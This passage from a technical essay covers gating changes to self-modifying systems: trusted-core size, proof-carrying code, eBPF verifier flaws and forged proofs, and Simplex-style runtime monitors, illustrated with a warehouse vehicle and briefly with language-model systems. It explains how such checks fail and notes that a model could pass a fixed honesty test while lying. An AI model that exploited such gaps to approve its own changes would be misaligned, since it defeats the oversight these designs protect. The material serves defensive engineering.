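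The core must also be impossible to bypass. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) found that eBPF programs could pass the Linux verifier and then break all its guarantees by calling helper functions, which are built-in kernel routines. A builder therefore has to list every routine that an approved program can call, and either check it too or remove access to it.

A delay between checking something and using it can also let an unchecked version through. In one of Wagner's examples, a program confirms that a file is an ordinary file and then opens it, but an attacker swaps the file in between. A gate has this flaw if it tests a planner and then fetches the planner again from the same place to install it. The gate should first copy the planner into its own memory, then test and install that copy.

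If the core is unreachable, the system must treat every request to it as refused. The current planner then stays in place, and the motor controller brakes if no approved command arrives within, say, a tenth of a second. This lets anyone who can crash the core stop the vehicle, so the rule suits machines that can stop safely. An aircraft would need a different backup.

No person or program should be able both to propose a change and to approve it. Security engineers call this separation of duties. The program that writes new planners must not hold a signing key or edit the policy file. The gate must run the tests itself or check evidence that the program cannot fake, because accepting the program's own test results would let the program approve its own work. Similarly, an engineer who rewrites the policy file should need a colleague's signature.

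PunkGo applies part of this rule. Only people can create agents, and an agent that delegates work can't pass on more authority than it has. But Zhang's threat model excludes attackers with administrator access to the computer, who could stop PunkGo and rewrite its records. An owner who runs an agent with administrator rights therefore gives it a way around the separation.

### How much size matters

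Appel and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ed Felten's finding that the first web browsers able to run Java programs averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. Multiplying this rate by a core's size gives a rough estimate of its expected number of such bugs, *b*. If bugs occur independently, the chance that the core has none is *e*^(−*b*).

| Lines in the core | Expected security bugs | Chance of none |
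|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 0.9 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 4% |
| 30 million | 10,000 | Practically zero |

Appel and colleagues built a checker with just under 2,700 lines of code. seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, has about 10,000, and a general-purpose operating system has on the order of 30 million. By Wagner's count, Windows XP had about 40 million lines, all of them in the trusted computing base.

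At this rate, even the smallest of these cores is more likely than not to contain a security bug, but it is short enough for people to examine every line. The rate comes from browser code, whereas 1,865 lines of the checker define the logic, the processor and what counts as safe, and only 803 are ordinary program code. An error in the definitions would lead the checker to verify the wrong statement, and nobody has measured how often such definitions contain errors.

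Code quality can matter more than size. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, flaws that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, per million lines of Android's C and C++ code. For Rust, a language designed to prevent them, the estimate is 0.2 per million lines. At those rates, 10,000 lines of C would contain about ten such flaws, and 30 million lines of Rust about six. The Rust estimate is based on a single bug in about five million lines, and Google's engineers caught that bug before release. Rust doesn't prevent other kinds of mistakes, such as a decision module that compares two distances the wrong way round.

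A core's security also depends on how many inputs it accepts and how complex they are. Murray and colleagues consider the code that checks untrusted inputs to be the most critical part of a TCB, because an error there may give an attacker direct access. A decision module that accepts two numbers needs very little of this code, but one that accepts a route in a flexible file format needs a parser, which an attacker can search for mistakes. Murray and colleagues would accept a larger TCB in exchange for a simpler interface.

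Code is also harder to review when its parts depend on each other. Sun argues that the 5,000-line proof checker is much simpler than its length suggests, because it consists mainly of 50 separate rules. A reviewer can understand each rule without knowing the others. A new feature in the existing verifier, by contrast, can affect how it handles every instruction.

The largest errors in estimating a TCB's size come from leaving code out of the count. Xen is a hypervisor, a program that lets several operating systems share one computer while keeping them apart, and people often argue for trusting it because it is small. But Murray and colleagues found that its TCB also included a complete operating system for managing the others, along with its tools and any software the administrator chose to run. They called this TCB "practically unbounded". *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* also found that Xen's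 TCB was large despite the hypervisor's small size, and divided the managing system into single-purpose components to reduce it.

### Core size against policy detail

A smaller core can usually enforce only a cruder policy, which rejects more good changes and actions or fails to prevent more harms. The simplest policy for the vehicle is to brake whenever anything is within 3 metres. This takes one measurement and one comparison, but the vehicle would never move in an aisle 2.5 metres wide.

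A rule based on stopping distance would let the vehicle pass shelves slowly, but it adds a speed sensor and an estimate of braking performance to the TCB. The owner may also want a clearance of 30 centimetres from shelves and 1.5 metres from people. To distinguish shelves from people in camera images, the core would need a neural network that nobody can fully verify. A simpler solution is a signed map of the shelves, with a rule that anything not on the map counts as a person. The vehicle will then make some needless detours around pallets, and the TCB will also have to include the map and a way to locate the vehicle on it.

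Appel and colleagues kept their checker simple by covering only a subset of the processor's instructions and treating all others as illegal. This restriction inconveniences compilers that would otherwise use the missing instructions, but it can't let an unsafe program through.

Linux developers instead kept adding checks and features to the eBPF verifier, which grew elevenfold, and programmers still complain about rejections. *Rex* attributes many of these rejections to a mismatch between what the programming language leads programmers to consider safe and what the verifier accepts. Moving the search outside the core doesn't remove the pressure to expand the core. Fink calls defining the safety policy a central design problem, because the policy must cover every instruction and kernel function that a program can use, and must change as they change.

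At Felten's rate, the 5,000 lines of Sun's checker would add one or two security bugs to the kernel but allow 403 more programs to be accepted. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. When the vehicle's gate rejects a good planner, the owner loses a few seconds per delivery, while a bug in the core could injure someone. It therefore makes sense to start with a crude policy, record what it rejects, and add detail only where the rejections are a serious problem.

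The core keeps no such record of harms that its policy leaves out. If its only rule concerns collisions, it will never log a blocked fire exit. The owner has to decide in advance whether to leave each such harm to ordinary tests and human supervision or to state it as another property and run the procedure again. A rule about fire exits would require adding their locations to the policy file and providing a backup other than braking, since a vehicle that stops in front of an exit breaks the rule.

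## Checking each change before it is installed

The gate must check whether each new planner complies with the rules the core enforces, without relying on the program that wrote the planner. One way to do this is proof-carrying code, in which each planner comes with a proof that it is safe.

Necula and Lee developed the method for operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). Programmers sometimes want their code to run inside the kernel, where it is fast but could damage everything else on the machine. The kernel is the host, and whoever supplies the code is the producer. On the warehouse vehicle, the gate is the host and the program that writes new planners is the producer.

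### How proof-carrying code works

1. The host publishes a safety policy. This sets out which operations the code may perform, which rules of logic a proof may use, and a precondition, which is what the host guarantees to be true when it starts the code.
2. The producer writes machine code, finds a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The host works through the code and computes a logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
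4. A small checker confirms that each step of the proof follows the rules and that the proof ends in this formula.
5. The host installs the code and runs it without further checks.

In step 3 the host uses only the policy and the code, so a producer can't substitute an easier formula.

In Necula and Lee's example, an operating system keeps a table with one entry for each user's process. Each entry has two 8-byte words, a tag and a data word. A process may read both words of its own entry but may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The producer wants to install a program that adds 1 to the data word when this is allowed. The kernel starts the program with the tag's address in register r0, so the data word is at r0 + 8.

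The table below shows each instruction in the program with the condition that must hold just before it runs. Here rd(*a*) means the program may read address *a*, wr(*a*) means it may write to *a*, and mem(*a*) is the word stored at *a*.

| | Instruction | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 ← r0 + 8 | rd(r0 + 8); rd(r0 + 8 − 8); if mem(r0 + 8 − 8) ≠ 0, then wr(r0 + 8) |
| 2 | r0 ← mem(r0 + 8) | rd(r0 + 8); rd(r1 − 8); if mem(r1 − 8) ≠ 0, then wr(r1) |
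| 3 | r2 ← mem(r1 − 8) | rd(r1 − 8); if mem(r1 − 8) ≠ 0, then wr(r1) |
| 4 | r0 ← r0 + 1 | if r2 ≠ 0, then wr(r1) |
| 5 | if r2 = 0, go to 7 | if r2 ≠ 0, then wr(r1) |
| 6 | mem(r1) ← r0 | wr(r1) |
| 7 | return | nothing |

The host fills in the right-hand column from the bottom up. For an instruction that sets a register, it copies the condition from the row below and replaces the register with its new value. For an instruction that uses memory, it also adds the requirement that the address is readable or writable. The top row then holds the condition that must be true when the program starts.

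The kernel's precondition guarantees rd(r0), rd(r0 + 8) and, if mem(r0) ≠ 0, wr(r0 + 8). The verification condition is that this precondition implies the top row for every value of r0 and all possible memory contents. The proof needs one arithmetic fact, r0 + 8 − 8 = r0. Because register arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴, this holds only if r0 is a valid 64-bit value, which the precondition also guarantees. After replacing r0 + 8 − 8 with r0, each part of the top row matches a part of the precondition.

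Suppose an attacker deletes instruction 5, so that the program always writes. The top row then requires wr(r0 + 8) whatever the tag contains. The old proof doesn't prove this new formula, and no proof of it can exist under sound rules, because it doesn't follow from the precondition. If someone instead swaps instructions 3 and 4, the top row stays the same, so the old proof still passes and the program is still safe. The host therefore doesn't need to protect the package from tampering in transit, since any altered package that passes the check is safe to accept.

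The whole package for this example was 340 bytes, and the host checked the proof in 1.4 milliseconds. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C code.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that determine whether an application should receive each packet arriving from a network. The kernel runs a filter on every packet, so speed matters. The policy let a filter read the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, and write only to the scratch memory. All jumps had to go forward, which guarantees that a filter finishes.

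They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. A simple theorem prover generated each proof in 5 to 10 seconds, except when it got stuck and a programmer had to add a fact about arithmetic.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All packets of the Internet Protocol (IP) | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
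| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| Packets for one TCP port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

They then used a 175 MHz machine to compare the filters with equivalent ones made safe in three other ways, running each on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network. The BSD Packet Filter (BPF) is an interpreter that checks every memory access as it happens. Software fault isolation inserts extra instructions that keep memory accesses inside a permitted area. The third method used a safe subset of the programming language Modula-3.

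The proof-carrying filters were the fastest. BPF filters took about ten times as long per packet, but much of that gap comes from interpretation. The comparison with fault isolation is more informative because Necula and Lee added the checks to the same assembly code. The proof-carrying versions ran about 25% faster, even though the fault-isolated ones followed a looser rule that let them read a 2,048-byte block around the packet.

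The proof needs checking only once. For the TCP filter, the time saved by running faster made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

These filters are tiny and have no loops. For a loop, the producer also has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true on every pass. Necula and Lee had to write the invariant by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine, but the host then checked the proof in 3.6 milliseconds. They warned that proofs can in principle grow exponentially with program size, though this hadn't happened in their examples.

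### Who writes the proofs

No program can find a safety proof for every safe program, but the producer can write programs that are easy to prove safe. Necula and Lee suggest inserting a run-time check where a proof is difficult. If the last lines of a planner replace any speed above 2 metres per second with 2, the proof that the planner never commands a higher speed needs to consider only those lines, however complicated the rest of the planner is.

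A certifying compiler produces the proof along with the machine code. Necula's textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code* describes how this works for programs in a memory-safe language. The compiler already has the type of each value, and for policies close to the language's own rules, the loop invariants consist mostly of these types. The compiler stays outside the TCB because the host rejects faulty proofs.

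People have usually written proofs of stronger properties by hand. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues use language models to automate the search for proofs in large verification projects. The model's mistakes only waste time, because a wrong proof step fails the check. This makes proof-carrying code more practical for a system that writes its own updates than it was in 1996, when a person had to help with the proofs.

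### Removing the condition generator

The checker in this design is small, but the host also has to compute the right formula. If the condition generator omitted the requirement wr(r1) for instruction 6, a producer could send a valid proof for a program that writes anywhere in memory.

Appel objected in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001) that this generator is itself a large trusted program. The one in Cedilla Systems' commercial system for Java programs had 23,000 lines of C. The host also had to trust a set of typing rules, such as the rule that if an address points to a pair of integers, then the word stored there is an integer. People had proved some rules of this kind sound on paper, but often for simplified versions of the real ones. Wu reports in *Interfacing Compilers, Proof Checkers, and Proofs for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2005) that other researchers later found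 one of the Java system's typing rules to be unsound.

Appel's remedy was to define safety directly in terms of what the processor does. A machine state consists of the registers *r* and the memory *m*. A step relation, written (*r*, *m*) ↦ (*r*′, *m*′), describes how one instruction changes the state. For example, the instruction that loads a word from address *r*(*j*) + *c* into register *i* has this definition:

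- *r*′(*i*) = *m*(*r*(*j*) + *c*);
- all other registers and the whole memory stay the same (leaving aside the register that tracks the program's position);
- the address *r*(*j*) + *c* is one that the policy allows the program to read.

The real processor doesn't enforce the last line, which is included so that a forbidden load has no next state in the logic. A program is then safe if, wherever the host places it in memory, every state it can reach has a next state, so it never gets stuck on a forbidden or illegal instruction.

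With this definition, the host needs only the claim "this sequence of numbers is safe" and a proof of it from the axioms of logic and arithmetic, so it doesn't have to compute a formula. The producer can still use typing rules, but must prove each one first. Appel defines a type as a set of values, so a typing rule becomes an ordinary statement about sets that can be proved.

This makes the gate smaller and more flexible. A producer who invents a better typing rule can send it with a proof of its soundness, and the host will accept programs that rely on the rule without any change to the trusted code. A fixed gate can therefore accept more good changes over time, as long as they can be justified from its original axioms.

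### The Princeton checker

Appel and colleagues built a checker for Sparc processor programs to find out how small the trusted part of this design could get.

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| *Definitions* | |
| Rules of logic | 135 |
| Arithmetic | 160 |
| How numbers encode instructions | 460 |
| What each instruction does | 1,005 |
| What counts as safe | 105 |
| *C program* | |
| Parser that reads the definitions | 428 |
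| Checking the proof | 167 |
| Storing the proof | 111 |
| Main program, input and output, error messages | 97 |
| **Total** | **2,668** |

Wu put the corresponding total for the Java system at about 26,000 lines: 23,000 for the generator, 1,400 for the proof checker, 800 for a program that guides the proof search and 700 for the typing rules.

Only 167 of the Princeton lines check proofs. More than half of the total describes the processor, so a reviewer would spend most of their time comparing definitions with the Sparc manual.

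The team made some unusual choices to keep the program and the definitions small. The C program uses no library functions and makes only two calls to the operating system, one to read input and one to quit. The parser is the largest part of the program, but without it the definitions would have been a list of 22,270 data entries that no person could review. Adding 55 lines for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers avoided millions of lines of axioms.

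The reduction moved a lot of work to the producer. According to Wu, a program's proof could be 1,000 times as large as the program. The typing rules were supported by about 165,000 lines of machine-checked proof, the subject of several doctoral theses. In 2005, Wu still called the soundness proof only "nearly complete". Appel and colleagues tested the checker on a set of lemmas that needed 4.2 million data entries, and the main check took 9.4 seconds on a 1 GHz computer.

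A second version added 366 trusted lines, for a total of 3,034, and made the proofs much smaller. The producer first sends its typing rules with proofs that they are sound, which the host checks once. Each program then comes only with hints, such as the type of each variable, and a small interpreter in the host applies the rules. The hints were still about 15 times as long as the program, measured in symbols. Checking a program of 1,816 instructions took 2.2 seconds on a 2.2 GHz computer. That delay would be acceptable for a vehicle that installs a new planner once a day.

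### Code that changes while it runs

A gate that checks a planner before installing it normally relies on the planner's code staying the same afterward. A just-in-time compiler, for example, violates this condition because it generates machine code while a program is running and then jumps to it.

Most program verification methods assume that a program's instructions stay fixed while it runs. Suppose a planner contains the instruction "add 1 to the speed" and another instruction that overwrites it with "add 5 to the speed". A proof based on the original text would no longer hold after the overwrite. Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007), in *Certified self-modifying code*, address this by treating code as ordinary data in memory that a program can change. The condition for running a block of code then specifies which instructions are in memory at that point. In the example, the proof would have to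 cover "add 1" before the overwrite and "add 5" after it, and show that the program never jumps to a half-written instruction.

Appel's definition of safety already allows for self-modifying programs, because each step decodes whatever instruction is in memory at that moment. The difficulty is finding proofs that they are safe.

Real processors store recently used instructions in a fast internal memory, the instruction cache, and may keep executing an old instruction after a program has overwritten it. In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Myreen includes this cache in the processor model and proves two versions of a compiler correct, one that generates all its code at once and another that generates code as needed.

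These results show that proofs about self-modifying code are possible, but a vehicle hardly needs them. Having the hardware block writes to a running planner's code is simpler, and it forces every change to pass through the gate. The proof then only has to cover fixed code.

### The Linux kernel and proofs from users

The closest thing to proof-carrying code in everyday use is the Linux kernel's eBPF system, which descends from the BPF interpreter in the packet-filter experiment. Its verifier, which has grown elevenfold, originally did all the analysis itself.

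The verifier follows every path through a program and records a range of possible values for each register, but not how registers depend on each other. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects for this reason. The program writes *u* bytes to an 800-byte buffer, where *u* is at most 800, and then writes up to 800 − *u* bytes immediately after them. The second write can't go past byte *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800. But the verifier records only that the second write's starting point and length are each between 0 and 800, so it adds the two ranges and concludes that the write might reach byte 1,600.

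Rejections like this also weaken security, because a checker that rejects too much puts pressure on its maintainers to add ways around it. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia et al., 2023) reports that, to get around the verifier's limits, developers have been adding the helper functions that break its guarantees.

When the verifier in Sun's system can't establish a safety condition, the kernel requests a proof from the user's side. Let *P* be what the verifier knows about the path so far and *C* the missing condition. The kernel sends out the formula "*P* and not *C*", which describes a run that follows the path and breaks the condition. If the user's side proves that this formula is contradictory, no such run exists and the verifier can continue. For the buffer program, the proof takes 33 steps and 852 bytes. It shows that the second write ends at byte 800 and that "800 >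 800" is false, so the formula is contradictory.

In Sun's system, the kernel pauses while a solver outside it searches for the proof. In another project, Proof-Carrying BPF, the compiler predicts which proofs the kernel will require and stores them in the program file. This is closer to Necula and Lee's original scheme, since the program arrives with its proofs. Cai and colleagues report that the two projects together let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject.

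The kernel's safety then depends on Sun's checker, which would be expected to have one or two security bugs at Felten's rate. While trying to prove the checker correct, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs, though not all of them would let an unsafe program through. Some rules for rewriting formulas were unsound. Such mistakes are easy to make with fixed-width arithmetic, where *x* + 1 > *x* is false for the largest 32-bit number even though it is true for all whole numbers. For some kinds of proof step, the checker read the input and accepted the user's conclusion without checking anything. Other bugs made the kernel read or write outside the intended memory. Cai and colleagues showed that an attacker could use the flaws to forge proofs for unsafe programs.

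Reviewers had missed all 13 bugs, including steps with no check at all, even though Sun had argued that the checker's separate rules make it easy to review. This suggests that ease of review is a poor substitute for a proof that the checker is correct.

Cai and colleagues wrote such a proof for a replacement, Keel. They first defined the checker as a mathematical function and proved that it accepts a proof only if the formula is contradictory. They then proved that about 6,600 lines of C implement this function, never access the wrong memory, and free all the memory they use. In tests on 1,891 proofs, Keel accepted every proof that the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid proofs that the old checker had rejected. Keel also rejected the forgeries. Overall, it ran 1.3 times as fast as the old checker.

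Keel also limits the time and memory it uses to check a proof, in proportion to the size of the input, and rejects any proof that exceeds either limit. Without these limits, an attacker who can't get a false proof accepted may still send a proof that takes hours to check. Any gate that accepts evidence from an untrusted source needs limits of this kind. On the vehicle, a long check could delay the decision module if the checker and the module share a processor.

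Appel's objection to the condition generator also applies here. Keel's TCB still includes the part of the eBPF verifier that writes the formula. If that part omits a requirement, Keel will correctly check a proof of the wrong statement. The TCB also includes the compiler, the program that prints the verified code as C, and descriptions of how C and the kernel's functions behave.

*Rex* drops this kind of checking altogether. Programmers instead write kernel extensions in the safe part of the Rust language, and a small run-time system stops extensions that run too long or use too much stack memory. This avoids the rejections, but the kernel then depends on the Rust compiler and the run-time system being correct.

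### Which changes suit proofs

Proofs work well for properties that can be stated exactly and that concern only the program, not the world around it. These include more than memory safety. For example, Necula's chapter describes a policy that forbids a program from sending data over the network after it has read a local file. The host adds an imaginary register that records which services the program has used, and requires "no file read so far" to hold at every call to the sending service. According to Necula, proof-carrying code can in principle enforce any policy that an interpreter could enforce by checking the program as it runs.

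The table applies this to changes that a vehicle or a language-model system might make to itself.

| Change | Property | Can a proof settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| New planner code | It never writes outside its own memory | Yes |
| New planner code | It returns a command within a million instructions | Yes, if each loop has a fixed limit |
| New planner code | It never commands more than 2 metres per second | Yes |
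| New planner code | It never causes a collision | Only with assumptions about sensors, brakes and people |
| Retrained weights | The program that uses them stays in its own memory | Yes, once for all possible weights |
| Retrained weights | The camera program recognises people in poor light | No, because nobody can define "looks like a person" exactly |
| Edited prompt | The model still follows the owner's rules | No, because English has no exact meaning |
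| Retrained language model | It is still honest | No, because there is no agreed formal statement |

The entry for memory safety after retraining holds because a neural network usually runs the same instructions whatever its weights are. A proof that treats the weights as arbitrary numbers therefore stays valid after every retraining. The proof does not show whether the network's answers are good.

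Honesty is hard to define formally. A definition would have to specify what a model believes and what it asserts, in terms of its weights and outputs, and require the two to agree for every possible input. Researchers have no accepted definition of a model's beliefs in those terms. A builder can substitute an exact requirement that a program can check, such as correct answers to 1,000 fixed questions. But a model could meet that requirement and still lie about everything else, and a proof that it meets the requirement would show nothing more than running the test would.

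Even where a proof is possible, it may not be the simplest option. If the planner runs on its own processor, the hardware already prevents it from writing to the core's memory, and a timer can stop it if it takes too long. Proofs are worthwhile where such protection would be too slow, as in the packet filters, or where stopping the program would cause problems. For example, a vehicle that brakes hard whenever its planner exceeds a time limit is safe but useless, so a proof that the planner will stay within the limit has some value even with a timer.

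### Cheaper evidence

Most gates in use rely on evidence that is easier to get than a proof, in particular signatures, tests and statistical bounds.

A digital signature shows that the holder of a certain key approved the code and that nobody has changed it since. It is quick to check, but Necula and Lee point out that it shows only where the code came from, and that someone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. Wu makes the same criticism of signed software updates. Signatures are still useful for passing on the result of a check. The owner of 200 vehicles could check each proof on one computer, sign the planners that pass, and have the vehicles check only the signature. This saves work but adds that computer and its key to every vehicle's TCB.

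Passing a test shows only that the code behaved correctly on the inputs tried. If a planner fails only when two people approach from opposite sides while the battery is low, a test suite without that combination will miss the failure. In the buffer program, if the second write's limit were 801 − *u* instead of 800 − *u*, a few test runs would miss the error unless one happened to fill the last byte. The proof would fail because its final step would need "801 > 800" to be false.

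If a planner completes *n* independent simulated journeys without a collision, then with 95% confidence its collision rate is below about 3/*n* per journey. After 10,000 collision-free journeys, the bound is 0.03%. For a vehicle that makes 500 journeys a day, that still allows about one collision a week. Lowering the bound to one collision in ten years would take about 5.5 million collision-free journeys.

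Such a bound applies only if the simulated journeys resemble the real ones, and it stops applying if the owner rearranges the warehouse. It also assumes that the planner was not one of many candidates. A planner that collides once in 5,000 journeys has about a 14% chance of completing 10,000 without a collision. If the producer submits 20 planners of this quality, two or three will probably pass, with the same test results as good ones. The gate therefore has to count the candidates and require more journeys as the number grows, even if it runs new, randomly chosen journeys for each candidate.

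For the warehouse vehicle, the gate can combine these kinds of evidence according to how much harm an error would do. It can require a proof that the new planner outputs only a steering angle and a permitted speed within the time limit, and use simulated journeys to decide whether the planner is better than the old one. A planner that wrongly passes the simulation may waste time or brake too often. Even with the proof, it could steer towards a person at a permitted speed. No check before installation can establish whether that would be dangerous, because it depends on where the person is standing at that moment.

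## Checking actions while the system runs

The decision module checks each command while the vehicle drives, to catch those that are dangerous only at a particular moment. It passes on the command from the advanced controller (the route planner) or substitutes one from the backup controller (the braking routine). The check doesn't depend on which version of the planner is running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety verification when the advanced controller changes. This is the method's main attraction for a vehicle that rewrites its own planner.

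### The Simplex architecture

Simplex arose from a problem in factories, where engineers were afraid to change working software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted an improvement that had already succeeded in a pilot plant. The technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

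The standard protection was to run copies of the software on several computers and use the majority's output, but this made upgrades harder, a problem Sha and colleagues called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the remaining computers outvoted the upgraded ones and the upgrade had no effect. If they upgraded the majority, a bug in the new version brought the system down.

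Their Simplex architecture drops the requirement that the computers agree. Two controllers may send different commands as long as both keep the machine within stated limits. Simplex replaces a controller in a running system in four steps:

1. It starts the new controller alongside the old one.
2. It feeds the new controller live data and monitors the output without using it.
3. It waits for that output to settle.
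4. It turns the old controller's output off and the new one's on.

A trusted safety controller stands by wherever a fault could cause damage. The new controller communicates with the rest of the system only through this safety controller, which can therefore cut it off.

The team demonstrated the design with a personal computer that balanced a pole. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. A version with three computers also withstood sabotage by someone with full administrator rights on one of them. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a deposition process used in making computer chips.

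Simplex thus lets a new version run on the real machine before anyone has verified it. The new version's mistakes lead to handovers instead of accidents, provided each handover comes early enough.

### Recoverable states and the switching rule

A system's state is its position, speed and anything else that affects its motion. A state is recoverable if the backup controller could take over and keep the system safe from then on. Suppose a vehicle is 8 metres from a wall, moving at 10 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It still meets its specification because it hasn't hit anything, but it needs 10 metres to stop, so a collision is certain and the state isn't recoverable.

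The backup determines which states are recoverable. A backup that can swerve as well as brake will recover from some states where braking alone fails, but people then have to verify the swerving.

The decision module must hand control to the backup when the next step could lead to a state from which the backup can no longer keep the system safe. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) describe a test with two conditions. Every state the system could reach before the next check must be safe, and every state it could be in at the next check must be recoverable. If either condition fails, the module switches to the backup.

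### The vehicle's stopping distance

Suppose the decision module checks the vehicle every *T* seconds. The worst case is that the planner accelerates as hard as possible, at *a*, right after a check and keeps doing so until the next one. For a vehicle that starts at speed *v* and can brake at *b*:

- it travels *vT* + *aT*²/2 before the next check;
- its speed is then *v* + *aT*;
- it travels another (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*) while braking to a halt.

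The clear distance it needs is therefore

*D* = *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*).

If the clear distance is less than *D*, the module has to brake now. The table uses *a* = 2 m/s² and *b* = 5 m/s² for a fast model that drives between warehouse buildings.

| Monitoring period *T* | Distance needed at 10 m/s | Highest speed with 12 m clear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 10.1 m | 10.9 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 11.4 m | 10.3 m/s |
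| 0.5 s | 17.4 m | 7.8 m/s |
| 1 s | 25.4 m | 5.4 m/s |

The motor and brakes are the same in every row. A vehicle with a slower monitor needs more room because the module has to allow for everything the planner could do between checks. The effect is proportionally larger at low speed. At 1 m/s, the vehicle needs 0.25 metres if the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and 1.15 metres if it checks every 0.5 seconds.

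*T* must include the whole delay from the sensor's measurement until the brakes engage. A module that runs ten times a second but uses readings that are half a second old needs at least the distance in the 0.5-second row.

The module can require less distance if it checks the actual command instead of assuming the worst one. If the planner commands a steady 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 11 metres at *T* = 0.1 s and 15 metres at *T* = 0.5 s.

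The formula applies to a stationary obstacle. If a person may walk towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s, the module must add the distance they could cover before the vehicle stops. At 10 m/s and *T* = 0.1 s, stopping takes up to 2.14 seconds, which adds 3.2 metres. If the sensor can be wrong by 20 centimetres, the module must add another 0.2 metres, for a total of 14.8 metres.

### Replacing the trusted backup with a checked plan

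Classic Simplex requires people to verify the backup controller and establish which states it can recover from. For straight-line braking, the stopping-distance formula is enough. According to *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), engineers can also calculate a backup and a switching rule directly for machines whose motion and limits follow linear equations. No such direct method exists for nonlinear machines, such as an aircraft in a turn.

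Their alternative, Black-Box Simplex, doesn't trust the backup controller. At each step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a plan that starts with this command and then takes the machine to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan keeps the machine safe indefinitely, the module stores it in place of the previous plan. Otherwise it keeps the previous plan.
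4. The machine carries out the next command in the stored plan.

For the vehicle, a plan might be "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a halt". If the planner proposes a command that no safe plan can follow, the module continues with the old plan, so the vehicle brakes. As in proof-carrying code, untrusted software does the searching and trusted software only checks the result.

The safety proof is an invariant argument. The system starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another plan that it has found safe, so it always has a safe plan stored. This holds even if both controllers send nonsense or nothing. A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the proof, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem. The advanced controller stays in charge throughout if it proposes only recoverable commands, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists,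 and the module accepts every safe plan.

### Filters that correct a command

Both versions of Simplex switch abruptly from one controller to another. A safety filter instead changes the command only as much as needed to keep the system safe. Let *h* be the vehicle's spare distance, the clear distance ahead minus its stopping distance at its current speed. The filter limits how fast *h* may shrink. A simple limit is the value of *h* per second, so 5 metres of spare distance may shrink at up to 5 m/s.

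If the vehicle accelerates at *u*, its spare distance shrinks at *v*(1 + *u*/*b*). The filter therefore allows any acceleration up to *b*(*h*/*v* − 1) and picks the allowed value closest to the planner's command. At 10 m/s this gives:

| Clear distance | Spare distance *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 14 m | 2 m/s² (the planner's maximum) |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
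| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

Simplex with a period of 0.1 seconds would not override the planner until 11.4 metres, and would then brake at full force. The filter is gentler but intervenes much earlier. A looser limit on *h* would delay the intervention and make it more abrupt. These figures assume continuous correction, so a filter that runs only at intervals also needs a margin for the time between corrections.

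For a machine with several controls, finding the smallest correction means solving an optimisation problem at every step. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for cases where the solver finds no answer. They describe a filter in daily use at the Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders run their own code on a group of small robots over the internet. The staff couldn't realistically verify every program, so they use the filter to keep the robots from colliding.

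The three designs place their trust in different components:

| Design | May be wrong without causing harm | Must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Classic Simplex | Advanced controller | Backup controller, switching rule, calculation of recoverable states |
| Black-Box Simplex | Advanced and backup controllers | First stored plan, simulator, test that a plan stays safe indefinitely |
| Safety filter | Advanced controller | Formula for the spare distance, program that finds the correction |

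All of them also depend on the sensors, the actuator path and a correct description of how the machine moves. Black-Box Simplex is the best choice where a good backup is hard to verify but easy to simulate. For the warehouse vehicle, whose backup only has to brake, Black-Box Simplex would add a simulator to the trusted computing base (TCB) for little benefit.

### Black-Box Simplex in simulation

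Mehmood and colleagues first tried their design on simulated robots that start around a circle and must cross to the opposite side. They weakened both controllers by cutting their calculations short. In a run with seven robots, the backup controller produced a plan at step 11 in which two robots' paths crossed. The decision module rejected it, and all seven robots followed the stored plan to safety. In a run with twelve robots, the module rejected ten plans, but every robot still reached its target. The closest pair were 1.724 units apart, against a required minimum of 1.7.

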